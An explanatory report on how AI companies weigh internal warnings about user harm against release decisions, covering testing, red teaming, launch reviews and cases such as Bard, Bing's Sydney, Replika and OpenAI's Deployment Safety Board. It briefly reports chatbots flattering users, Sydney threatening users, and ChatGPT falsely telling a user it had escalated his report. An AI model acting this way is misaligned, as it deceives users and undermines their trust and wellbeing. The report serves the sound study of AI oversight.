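# Internal safety warnings at AI companies and the decision to release products flagged for user harm

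## How a consumer AI product is cleared for release, and where a warning can enter

Companies that offer chatbots, companion apps and image generators test each new version before releasing it to the public. During testing, some employees and advisers come to think that the product will hurt people, for example by feeding a user's delusions or making a lonely teenager depend on it. Injury to people who use a product, or whom others target with it, is called *user harm*. The large AI companies have published safety frameworks, but these deal mainly with *catastrophic risk* (biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems). Warnings about user harm have often had to go through less formal channels. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a ChatGPT update that flattered users, OpenAI conceded that it had reviewed general model behaviour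 less formally than the risks it tracks. A warning matters if it reaches the *release decision*, when a named person or group ships the product, ships it with changes, delays it or drops it.

### One product, from idea to monitoring

Suppose a company wants to give its chatbot a more affectionate voice that uses pet names, asks about the user's day and sounds sorry when the user leaves. The steps below are typical of what companies have described, though no company follows this exact list.

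It is easiest to object to a product before anyone has built it. *Making the Right Thing* (2025), a study of how teams choose among AI concepts, found that when practitioners compared several ideas at once, they often gave priority to ethical risks and rejected some ideas mainly because of them. The paper also cites earlier research in which teams raised such concerns informally and then set them aside to meet deadlines. At the invented company, a designer might say in a meeting that the voice seems aimed at lonely people, and the product manager would hear the concern but perhaps nobody would write it down.

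Engineers then train the model, which has already learned from a large body of text, by showing it examples of good answers and applying reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals score them, and each adjustment makes high-scoring responses more likely. If one of those signals is the user's thumbs-up, affectionate responses may score very well, since user feedback can favour agreeable answers, as OpenAI found. A safety researcher who notices this would send a memo or a chat message to whoever runs the training, who can change the weights. At Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, a team called Safeguards does this work. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the team can ask for changes to the reward models or to a released model's standing instructions.

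Automated tests follow, in which software sends the candidate model a fixed set of prompts and a second model usually grades the answers. Anthropic tests its models on clear violations of its rules, ambiguous requests and long conversations, and has people check the grading. A warning at this step is a bad score, which goes to the safety team and the manager responsible for the launch.

*Red teaming* is less scripted. Staff or outsiders deliberately try to make the product behave harmfully. The closest real product to the affectionate voice is GPT-Live, a pair of OpenAI voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes how red teamers first tested the models before any safety training, to get a baseline, and ran two more rounds as the safeguards improved. They probed for problems including self-harm, scams, child-like voices and emotional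 reliance, and engineers used the early findings to decide what to work on first. Red teamers normally report in writing to the safety team, but some of what they learn is hard to put in a report because the model hasn't broken a rule. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that outsiders who tried an earlier ChatGPT voice in 2024 thanked it more often than usual and told it "I'll miss you" at the end.

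Experienced staff also talk to the model and judge how it behaves, which OpenAI calls a *vibe check*. They may give a warning in one line in a chat channel, for example that the voice feels clingy. The product lead has to weigh that line against charts, most of which come from the next step.

In an *A/B test*, the company gives the old version to one group of users and the new version to another, then compares ratings, preferences and how often people come back. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That inference is shaky when the chatbot has an affectionate voice, because dependent users return as well as satisfied ones. A data scientist could point this out to the product lead, though it would mean arguing against a good test result.

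Safety, policy and legal staff then hold a launch review to check whether the company has dealt with the risks found so far. These reviews are routine at large companies. Microsoft reported nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses, in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Someone who still objects can formally escalate the concern to an executive or a standing committee, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or its board's Safety and Security Committee. Outside clinicians can object too, usually through the staff who hired them. Georgetown Law (2025) questioned whether OpenAI's clinical advisers can shape the company's behaviour when their advice conflicts with making money.

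All of this assumes that somebody speaks up. The product managers interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) relied on other teams to bring ethical issues to them, and then often left the decision to managers higher up. When every team supposes that another one has the matter in hand, the concern may never get as far as the review. Speaking up has a price as well. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work, most of them interview studies. More than 120 of the papers reported that companies often gave it low priority, and many described pushback from leadership when it would cost money or delay a launch. Staff also had to fit their tests into timetables that product teams had set, which left time only for a shallow look. Practitioners named four things that can win leaders over: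 making the work less laborious, long-term profit and reputation, demand from customers and users, and compliance with regulation. A warning that the legal department can restate as a compliance problem, or that customers are already raising, probably has better odds than one that rests on a tester's worry about loneliness. (Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and the studies lean heavily towards the United States.)

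After release, the company monitors conversations with classifiers, which are models trained to spot particular kinds of content. Trust and safety staff investigate what the classifiers flag, and users can complain. Staff can still disagree at this stage. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes a dispute between investigators and lawyers at OpenAI over how often to alert the police. A user's complaint may also never reach staff. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a man whom the chatbot had led to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. When Brooks asked to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT assured him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. Adler, who used to work on safety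 at OpenAI, wrote that this was false.

### Blocking, tracking and the four answers

A bad test result halts a release only if the test is a *blocking evaluation*. The release then waits until the company fixes the problem or someone with authority waives it. If the test is a *tracking evaluation*, the company records the result and the launch proceeds. The same score on the same prompts can be used either way, and it is often hard for outsiders to tell which.

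Some companies have written down a rule for blocking releases that pose catastrophic risk. In its filing for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft undertook to pause development and deployment if it finds a frontier risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. It has been less clear whether emotional reliance can block a release. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. About two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that both versions scored slightly worse on that test than the models they replaced, and promises further investigation. This small decline did not block the release. The launch review of GPT-Live also separated emotional reliance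 from catastrophic risk. The Safety Advisory Group's published finding covers biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, while the emotional-reliance scores appear elsewhere in the system card.

A company can answer a warning in four ways.

- **Block.** The product does not ship in that form, and the affectionate voice goes back to the designers or into a drawer.
- **Delay.** The company still means to ship but wants more time or more evidence. OpenAI took this course with an erotic "adult mode" for ChatGPT after advisers warned of emotional dependence, according to Dagens' *Sexy suicide coach*, which relays other outlets.
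- **Ship with safeguards.** When Anthropic found before launch that a tool for operating computers could help spammers, it built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspect accounts, then released it.
- **Ship unchanged.** OpenAI did this with the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, when good A/B results outweighed its testers' unease.

In practice, a delay with no end date is hard to tell from a block, and a safeguard may be too weak to address the warning that prompted it. GPT-Live, for example, can interrupt a dangerous conversation, play a spoken safety message or end the call. These measures suit a crisis but would do much less for someone who has slowly stopped seeing friends.

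### Why user harm resists a pass mark

To test for a dangerous capability, experts ask the model for help with a specific task and see whether they get it. These tests have their own problems, but one clear success shows that the model has the capability. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), a comment on the April 2025 update, states that it is harder to predict what a change of tone will do than what could go wrong if a model supplies specific harmful information.

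Signs of harm are hard to detect in an A/B test partly because they are rare. OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 10,000 people in each group, about 15 people in the ordinary group would show heightened attachment. If the affectionate voice raised the rate by a third, the other group would have 20. But chance alone typically shifts the gap between two such groups by about six people, so the company couldn't tell whether the voice had caused the increase. To detect it reliably (80% power at the usual 5% significance level), the company would need roughly 110,000 people in each group. OpenAI said its own A/B measurements for GPT-5.1 had "wide error bars" for this reason.

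Finding the cases is also difficult. A hypothetical detector might catch 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flag only 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would find about six of the seven real cases and wrongly flag about a hundred other people. Experts also disagree about which responses are good. OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time when rating the model's responses as desirable or undesirable. If a company required 95% of answers to be good, whether a model passed would depend partly on which clinicians rated them.

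A request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something different after an hour of despairing messages or a conversation the previous week, and a test that scores single messages cannot catch this. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says its safeguards can fall short in long conversations. By May 2026 the company had trained ChatGPT to use earlier warning signs, including short notes carried over from previous conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long suicide and self-harm scenarios improved by 50%, but it gives no starting rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model still fails.

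The harm also depends on who is talking, and for how long. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that voice made no difference, and that the people who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use caused the harm, since unhappy people may talk to chatbots more. But even if every answer passed review, the affectionate voice could still hurt people by increasing the time they spend with the product, and those extra hours would count as success in the A/B test. Users also often like warmth. When OpenAI made its default model less validating in August 2025, some users said that they had lost a friend.

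Better tests help, up to a point. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners lacked tools for judging emotional manipulation in dialogue. OpenAI has since built several tests of emotional reliance, but these can give conflicting results. On difficult prompts from real users, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 out of 1 on emotional reliance, against 0.88 for its predecessor, a drop that was not statistically significant. On prompts that OpenAI had generated, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI cautioned that strong results on the generated prompts may not carry over to real use. Whether a new model counts as "no worse than before" also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. GPT-5.1 Instant did worse on emotional reliance than the October 2025 model but better than the August model.

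### What the evidence can bear

Outsiders rarely see a release decision being made. They reconstruct it later, mostly from four kinds of material.

Court documents can contain the best available evidence, namely emails and memos that employees wrote before anyone knew the outcome. But a lawyer for one side chose which of them to quote, and a complaint consists of allegations. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a newly unredacted complaint by Kentucky's attorney general against a maker of companion chatbots. Oberoi could not reproduce the alleged behaviour, but this does little to refute the complaint because the conversations date from 2025 and the company has since added safety measures.

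Sworn testimony carries a penalty for lying, and the other side can cross-examine the witness. But the testimony is still one person's memory, often years old, and the witness may have a stake in the outcome.

A company's post-mortem draws on records that nobody else has, and it is most trustworthy where it embarrasses the company. When OpenAI wrote that it had launched despite its testers' doubts and that this was "the wrong call", it had little reason to invent the fact. But the company still chose what to measure and publish. Georgetown Law pointed to OpenAI's own warning that its future mental-health figures might not be comparable with past ones.

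Anonymous interviews fill in what companies leave out, but readers cannot judge the speakers' motives. Hill and Valentino-DeVries spoke to more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others who feared for their jobs. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem on the April 2025 update that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both statements can be true if the channel was outside the formal test, but someone who read only the post-mortem would think the warning was vaguer than it was.

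One of the two biases affecting all four kinds of material is that people remember the warnings that came true. In the year before its May 2025 post-mortem, OpenAI shipped five major updates to the same model. It did not report whether testers had also felt uneasy about the updates that caused no scandal. If testers had doubts about every update, their doubts about the bad one were weaker evidence of a problem than they now seem.

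The other bias is that publicly known cases come disproportionately from launches that went ahead, so no one can work out from them how often warnings succeed. A product that a company quietly stops injures no one, so no one sues over it and reporters seldom hear of it. The company also has little reason to announce that it nearly shipped something harmful. Microsoft's 2,500 reviews in a year probably included some refusals and many redesigns.

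## Warnings around the first chatbots, 2020 to 2023

### OpenAI's first customers

In 2020 OpenAI had no chatbot of its own. It sold access to its language model through an API, which let other companies build products that sent text to the model and received replies. OpenAI's earliest internal warnings about user harm were therefore about apps that it didn't run but could cut off.

Replika is an app in which people create an AI friend. Artem Rodichev, then its head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual exchanges were common. Replika boomed during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to look at it more closely. Adler, then on OpenAI's safety and policy staff, recalled that when Replika started charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to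 cope with depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

Gretchen Krueger, who did policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Nobody had trained the model to give therapy, and it sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. Her tests show that a desperate user might receive such answers, but we can't tell how often they occurred because the published account gives neither the number of prompts nor a failure rate.

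Staff then argued in memos and on Slack about AI companionship and emotional manipulation. Krueger and some others thought it risky to let Replika use the technology. Their opponents argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. That argument has some force, since Replika's users had chosen the app and many of them said it was helping them. Their distress when the price changed can even count against a ban, which would take the companion away altogether. But respecting a person's choice assumes that they know roughly what they are choosing, and someone who opens a friendship app for comfort has not agreed to receive detailed guidance on self-harm.

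The autonomy argument was weaker still when OpenAI's model produced sexual content that adult users had not chosen. One example was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on the model. According to *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, executives noticed in early 2021 that a large part of the game's traffic was sexual or otherwise unfit for work. The game sometimes steered players into violent sexual exploitation that they had not asked for, and it turned tame sexual prompts into much more intense scenes. On OpenAI's own interface for developers, if a user wrote that a man and his daughter entered a room, the model continued with incest uncomfortably often, according to one person familiar with the matter.

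OpenAI removed AI Dungeon from its platform. Its relationship with Replika also ended, though the published account does not say which side ended it. In late 2021, safety employees wrote some of the company's first content policies, which forbade erotic content for the first time. They banned it partly because their moderation tools were too imprecise to separate the erotica they might have allowed from content involving minors or non-consent, and partly because some employees feared that erotica would crowd out everything else on the platform.

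The warnings led the company to give up customers and write a rule, but the rule covered sexual content, which was only part of what had worried Krueger. A lonely person can come to depend on a chatbot that writes nothing sexual, and OpenAI did not study its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until 2024. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She and Adler spoke years later, after both had left the company, and the AI Dungeon account comes from unnamed people. The evidence for the policy itself is stronger, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse erotic requests from its first release, and the ban was still in place in early 2026, when the company delayed a planned "adult mode".

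### Google keeps its chatbots in the laboratory

Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, a model trained on conversations from public social media. On Google's measure of whether replies made sense and were specific to the conversation, Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people. Google declined to release even a research demo, citing the difficulty of making such models safe and unbiased. It presented a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 but did not release that to the public either.

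The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two engineers behind this work, had pressed Google to release a public demo and add the chatbot to its voice assistant. According to the Journal, executives refused, at least once saying that the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two engineers left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. Shazeer later said he thought fear of damaging their brands kept large companies from launching anything fun.

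Both explanations may be right, since an offensive chatbot would have hurt Google's users as well as its reputation. Outsiders can't tell how much of the restraint came from staff who warned of harm and how much from executives protecting a very profitable search engine. In Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), employees described a company that was wary of the technology's power and the ethical questions it raised. One former employee said that Google's own engineers had trouble getting access to the most advanced models.

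Google also did not listen to its ethicists during these years. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, were pushed out in December 2020 and February 2021 after a dispute over the company's research on fairness. A former employee told Bloomberg that managers discouraged work on fairness in machine learning, and that such work had counted against the employee in a performance review.

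Google's decision to hold back Meena and LaMDA did not keep this kind of product from the public, because it did not bind other companies and employees who disagreed with it could leave. Character.AI opened to users in 2022. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, later sued the company, alleging that a chatbot he was in love with had prompted him to kill himself. The company later barred teenagers from open-ended chats and then settled the lawsuit. Google rehired De Freitas and Shazeer in 2024 as part of a deal to license Character.AI's technology.

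### Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By December, Google's leaders had declared a "code red" and become more willing to take risks. Employees told Bloomberg that leaders expected the public to forgive faults in new products that the company called "experiments".

That same month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the responsible innovation group, which was charged with upholding the company's AI principles. Google scores its products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for release. Gennai advised that products would still need 100% on child safety to launch, but that there might be no time to wait for perfection in other areas. For fairness, the company's term for reducing bias, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough. A lower pass mark for fairness would let Google run the same tests as before and still release products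 that would earlier have failed.

Shortly before launching Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, Google asked employees to try it. One concluded that it was "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in a message group and pleaded with Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note and many agreed with it, but no rule at Google required anyone to answer it.

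In March, members of Gennai's team formally warned in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation, and Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards.

Gennai disputes that account. She said in her statement that the decision was not hers alone. According to her, she added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and escalated the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided to go ahead with a limited experimental launch, with better guardrails and suitable disclaimers. The two accounts conflict over who decided, but they agree that the reviewers judged Bard unready and that Google launched it within weeks. Gennai's statement doesn't make clear whether the senior leaders saw the reviewers' conclusion or only a longer list of risks. The difference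 matters because leaders who saw only a list of risks would be more likely to discuss safeguards than whether to stop the launch.

Bloomberg drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers, which is a good deal of evidence, though people unhappy with a decision are more likely to talk to a reporter. Some at Google believed that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. A spokesperson said that responsible AI remained a top priority. Bloomberg named no one who was hurt by Bard's advice, and a diver could have been hurt only by trusting a product labelled as an experiment. But two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, with exceptions for sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Workers responsible for safety also said they had been told not to try to kill any generative AI tool in development,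 which, if accurate, means they could not hope to block a release.

### Bing

Microsoft had moved first, opening a preview of a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. The chatbot was built on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and sometimes called itself Sydney. In long conversations it made threatening comments to users, and it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him.

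Microsoft responded within days, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model and that the model tended to pick up the user's tone. It admitted that it had not fully foreseen people using a search tool for general conversation. On 17 February it limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. The limit was crude, but it rightly targeted long conversations, where most of the threats and declarations had occurred. It made little difference to most users because, according to Microsoft, only about 1% of conversations ran past 50 messages. Microsoft began to relax the limits within a week.

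Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would have been impossible to discover in the laboratory. He may be right, but Microsoft had already tried the chatbot outside the laboratory. In November 2022, more than two months before the launch, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Bing chatbot called Sydney was misbehaving and had turned rude, describing much the same conduct that made headlines in February. There is no public record of whether the complaint reached anyone with a say in the release. One angry post among thousands is easy to miss, and its significance is clearer in hindsight.

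Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the episode started a new discussion inside OpenAI about how a misaligned model might manipulate people. It also raised a procedural question, because Microsoft had run its early trial in India without approval from the body responsible for granting it.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI jointly set up the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. Microsoft had the right to put OpenAI's models into its own products, so a safety review inside OpenAI alone could not have covered every launch. On paper, the DSB was the strongest check described in this report, because a release required its approval.

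OpenAI's safety review was new and improvised. Helen Toner, who sat on the company's board of directors, testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", so nobody has a clear-cut way to test them for safety. By her account, the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the testimony live.

Three disputes about the DSB became part of the case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The earliest arose from a board meeting in the winter of 2022, when Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes reporting on both events by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Hagey's reporting relies on insiders, some of whom had voted to remove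 Altman.

The India test is better documented. Windows Central, also following the Journal, reports that Microsoft ran the test without approval from the joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about it. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. The company then corrected itself, acknowledging that small trials had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It also acknowledged that the DSB had not reviewed the trials beforehand, though the board approved them later. The missing approval is therefore no longer disputed, but people still differ over how much to blame Altman. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, writes that he "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test, while other summaries fault him only for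 keeping it from the directors.

The third dispute is about GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023. There is sworn testimony about this dispute. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now owns the rival company xAI, sued in 2024, accusing Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. His lawyers used the trial in Oakland to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

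Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, also testified that Altman had been dishonest about the legal department's position on GPT-4 Turbo, according to a report reposted by SarkariForms. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, contended that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none, according to Piedmont Exedra.

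Molo's version combines claims that need separate evidence. Altman may have misreported what the lawyers thought even if GPT-4 Turbo did not need the DSB's approval, and the model may have gone through the DSB whatever he said to Murati. OpenAI's side pressed this point when it questioned Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, in October 2025. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo against Altman that included a section on the alleged lie about the DSB, but he said under oath that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. All the screenshots in that section had come from Murati, and he had never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was at issue. In hindsight, he realised that he also hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. He said he had believed Murati and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

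Murati is therefore the most important witness, because she had the conversation with Altman. McCauley's testimony and Sutskever's memo are weaker evidence than they seem if both depend on what Murati told them. Hagey's reporting, as thezvi summarises it, adds that the head lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to him. On that evidence, it seems more likely than not that Altman gave Murati a false account of the legal advice, though he may have misunderstood the lawyer rather than lied. It is still uncertain whether the model needed approval. Thezvi thinks Altman deserved to be fired but considers the decision to skip the DSB "not crazy". OpenAI won the trial, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) notes, but the lawsuit was about the company's nonprofit commitments, so the outcome does not settle which models the DSB should have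 reviewed.

No one whose testimony is described here claimed that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. The dispute was over whether the check applied. That is a more basic problem than a check that gives the wrong answer, because a safety board that hears about a test only afterwards cannot object before it happens.

### Safety approvals and the firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The evidence since then supports a narrower explanation than the one many people accepted at the time, which was that a cautious board had tried to stop a reckless company.

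The safety approvals mattered to the directors mainly as evidence about Altman's honesty. They were part-time outsiders who depended on management to tell them what was being released and who had approved it. Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Some of what they did know came by accident. Nathan Labenz, an outside tester on the GPT-4 red team, has said that an early version would help plan a terrorist attack, and that a version labelled as safer was almost the same. He went to a board member himself and said the directors really needed to try the model.

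The directors also had grievances unrelated to safety. They were surprised that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and Hagey reports that he falsely told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Thezvi considers that false claim alone sufficient grounds for dismissal and rejects the idea that the firing was about AI safety. Murati raised a similar concern at the trial about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*).

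OpenAI's later board made the same distinction. It hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and announced in March 2024 that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. These findings deserve some caution because the company commissioned the review and published only a summary, but Altman's critics agree with the first one. That finding is also a slightly odd reassurance. Even if every product turns out to be harmless, a company has a safety problem when its directors can't trust what the chief executive tells them about safety approvals, because they can't tell whether the products are safe.

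The directors weakened their case by the way they acted. Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors because he thought Altman would make the discussions disappear if he learned of them, and he used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He testified that the process was rushed and the board was inexperienced. The directors asked staff to accept a new chief executive but never gave them a detailed explanation. When Altman returned, Toner and McCauley left the board.

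### What a warning could achieve before and after ChatGPT

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, and then released it in stages over several months. Critics called the fear overblown or the decision a publicity stunt. In a 2025 post on safety, OpenAI described its approach as outsized caution relative to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He argued that OpenAI had learned something at each stage of the release, and that the new post set a burden of proof under which staff would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to get a launch stopped.

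The burden of proof seems to have shifted to the people raising concerns after ChatGPT's release. Before then, concerns about possible harm were enough to delay a model for months, keep a chatbot in the laboratory or help end a customer's access, even without evidence that anyone had been injured. When Google's reviewers found in March 2023 that a product could cause harm, the company released it with guardrails and disclaimers and called it an "experiment". Microsoft limited the number of messages in Bing chats after the public had seen the chatbot's threats.

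One reason is that waiting had become a commercial risk. Google feared for its search business, and several workers who talked to Bloomberg connected the change directly to the code red. OpenAI changed less visibly. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial, because colleagues used to judging a demonstration by how impressive it was did not see why usage mattered. With those figures, the company could ask anyone who wanted to delay a change to ChatGPT how many users the delay would lose.

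But the companies had little to lose by holding back their earlier systems, because GPT-2, Meena and LaMDA were research projects with no customers waiting and no chatbot was yet on the market. Some limits also survived the later rush to release. Google kept its 100% threshold for child safety, and OpenAI's ban on erotica outlasted ChatGPT's first two years. The companies had written both down before anyone was arguing about a particular launch date. Krueger and her colleagues had needed to persuade OpenAI to risk losing one app developer, whereas Gennai's reviewers were asking Google to hold back its answer to ChatGPT when the public could already use Bing's chatbot.

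## Written release rules and who has the final say

Since late 2023 the large AI companies have written many more rules about what they may release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out a month after the company's directors tried to remove Altman, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published comparable documents. Nearly all of these rules concern catastrophic risk, but they still matter for user harm because they are the companies' fullest account of who may stop a release.

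### A model's path through OpenAI's framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the current one. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no replacement in its posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI has meanwhile published early guidelines for safety cases and an account of its safety reviews from training to release.

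The framework tracks three capabilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it would significantly widen an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create a new one. The process belongs to OpenAI alone, unlike the Deployment Safety Board, which it set up with Microsoft.

1. Staff check whether the framework covers the launch. It covers every frontier model meant for outside users, and a significant new feature if that feature makes the earlier reports out of date. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, settles doubtful cases.
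2. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, to see what a determined attacker could get out of it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG then decides that the model has crossed a threshold, decides that it hasn't, or asks for a deeper study, such as red teaming by experts.
3. For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.
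4. The SAG judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.
5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, approves or rejects the recommendation and accepts whatever risk is left.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions and can demand reports. The board may reverse a decision.

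OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot stop a launch. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who has the last word within the group. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The SAG is supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. If a chief executive overrode the group, there would be a record, because OpenAI undertakes to document the SAG's reasoning and to give employees a summary on request, with some limits for sensitive information.

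Employees can also report a suspected breach of the framework through the company's policy on raising concerns. Someone who thinks OpenAI skipped a biology test could use this policy, but a tester who thinks an affectionate voice will make lonely people dependent has no breach to report.

Even for catastrophic risk, the rules leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post on the 2025 version, praises the framework's clearer structure but objects that OpenAI never states how confident it must be in its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

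OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. When it gave a model called Astra that rating on 1 September 2026, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can delay

OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee in September 2024, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. This wording leaves unclear whether the committee could delay a release by itself. Seven months later, the Preparedness Framework gave the board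 the power to reverse decisions.

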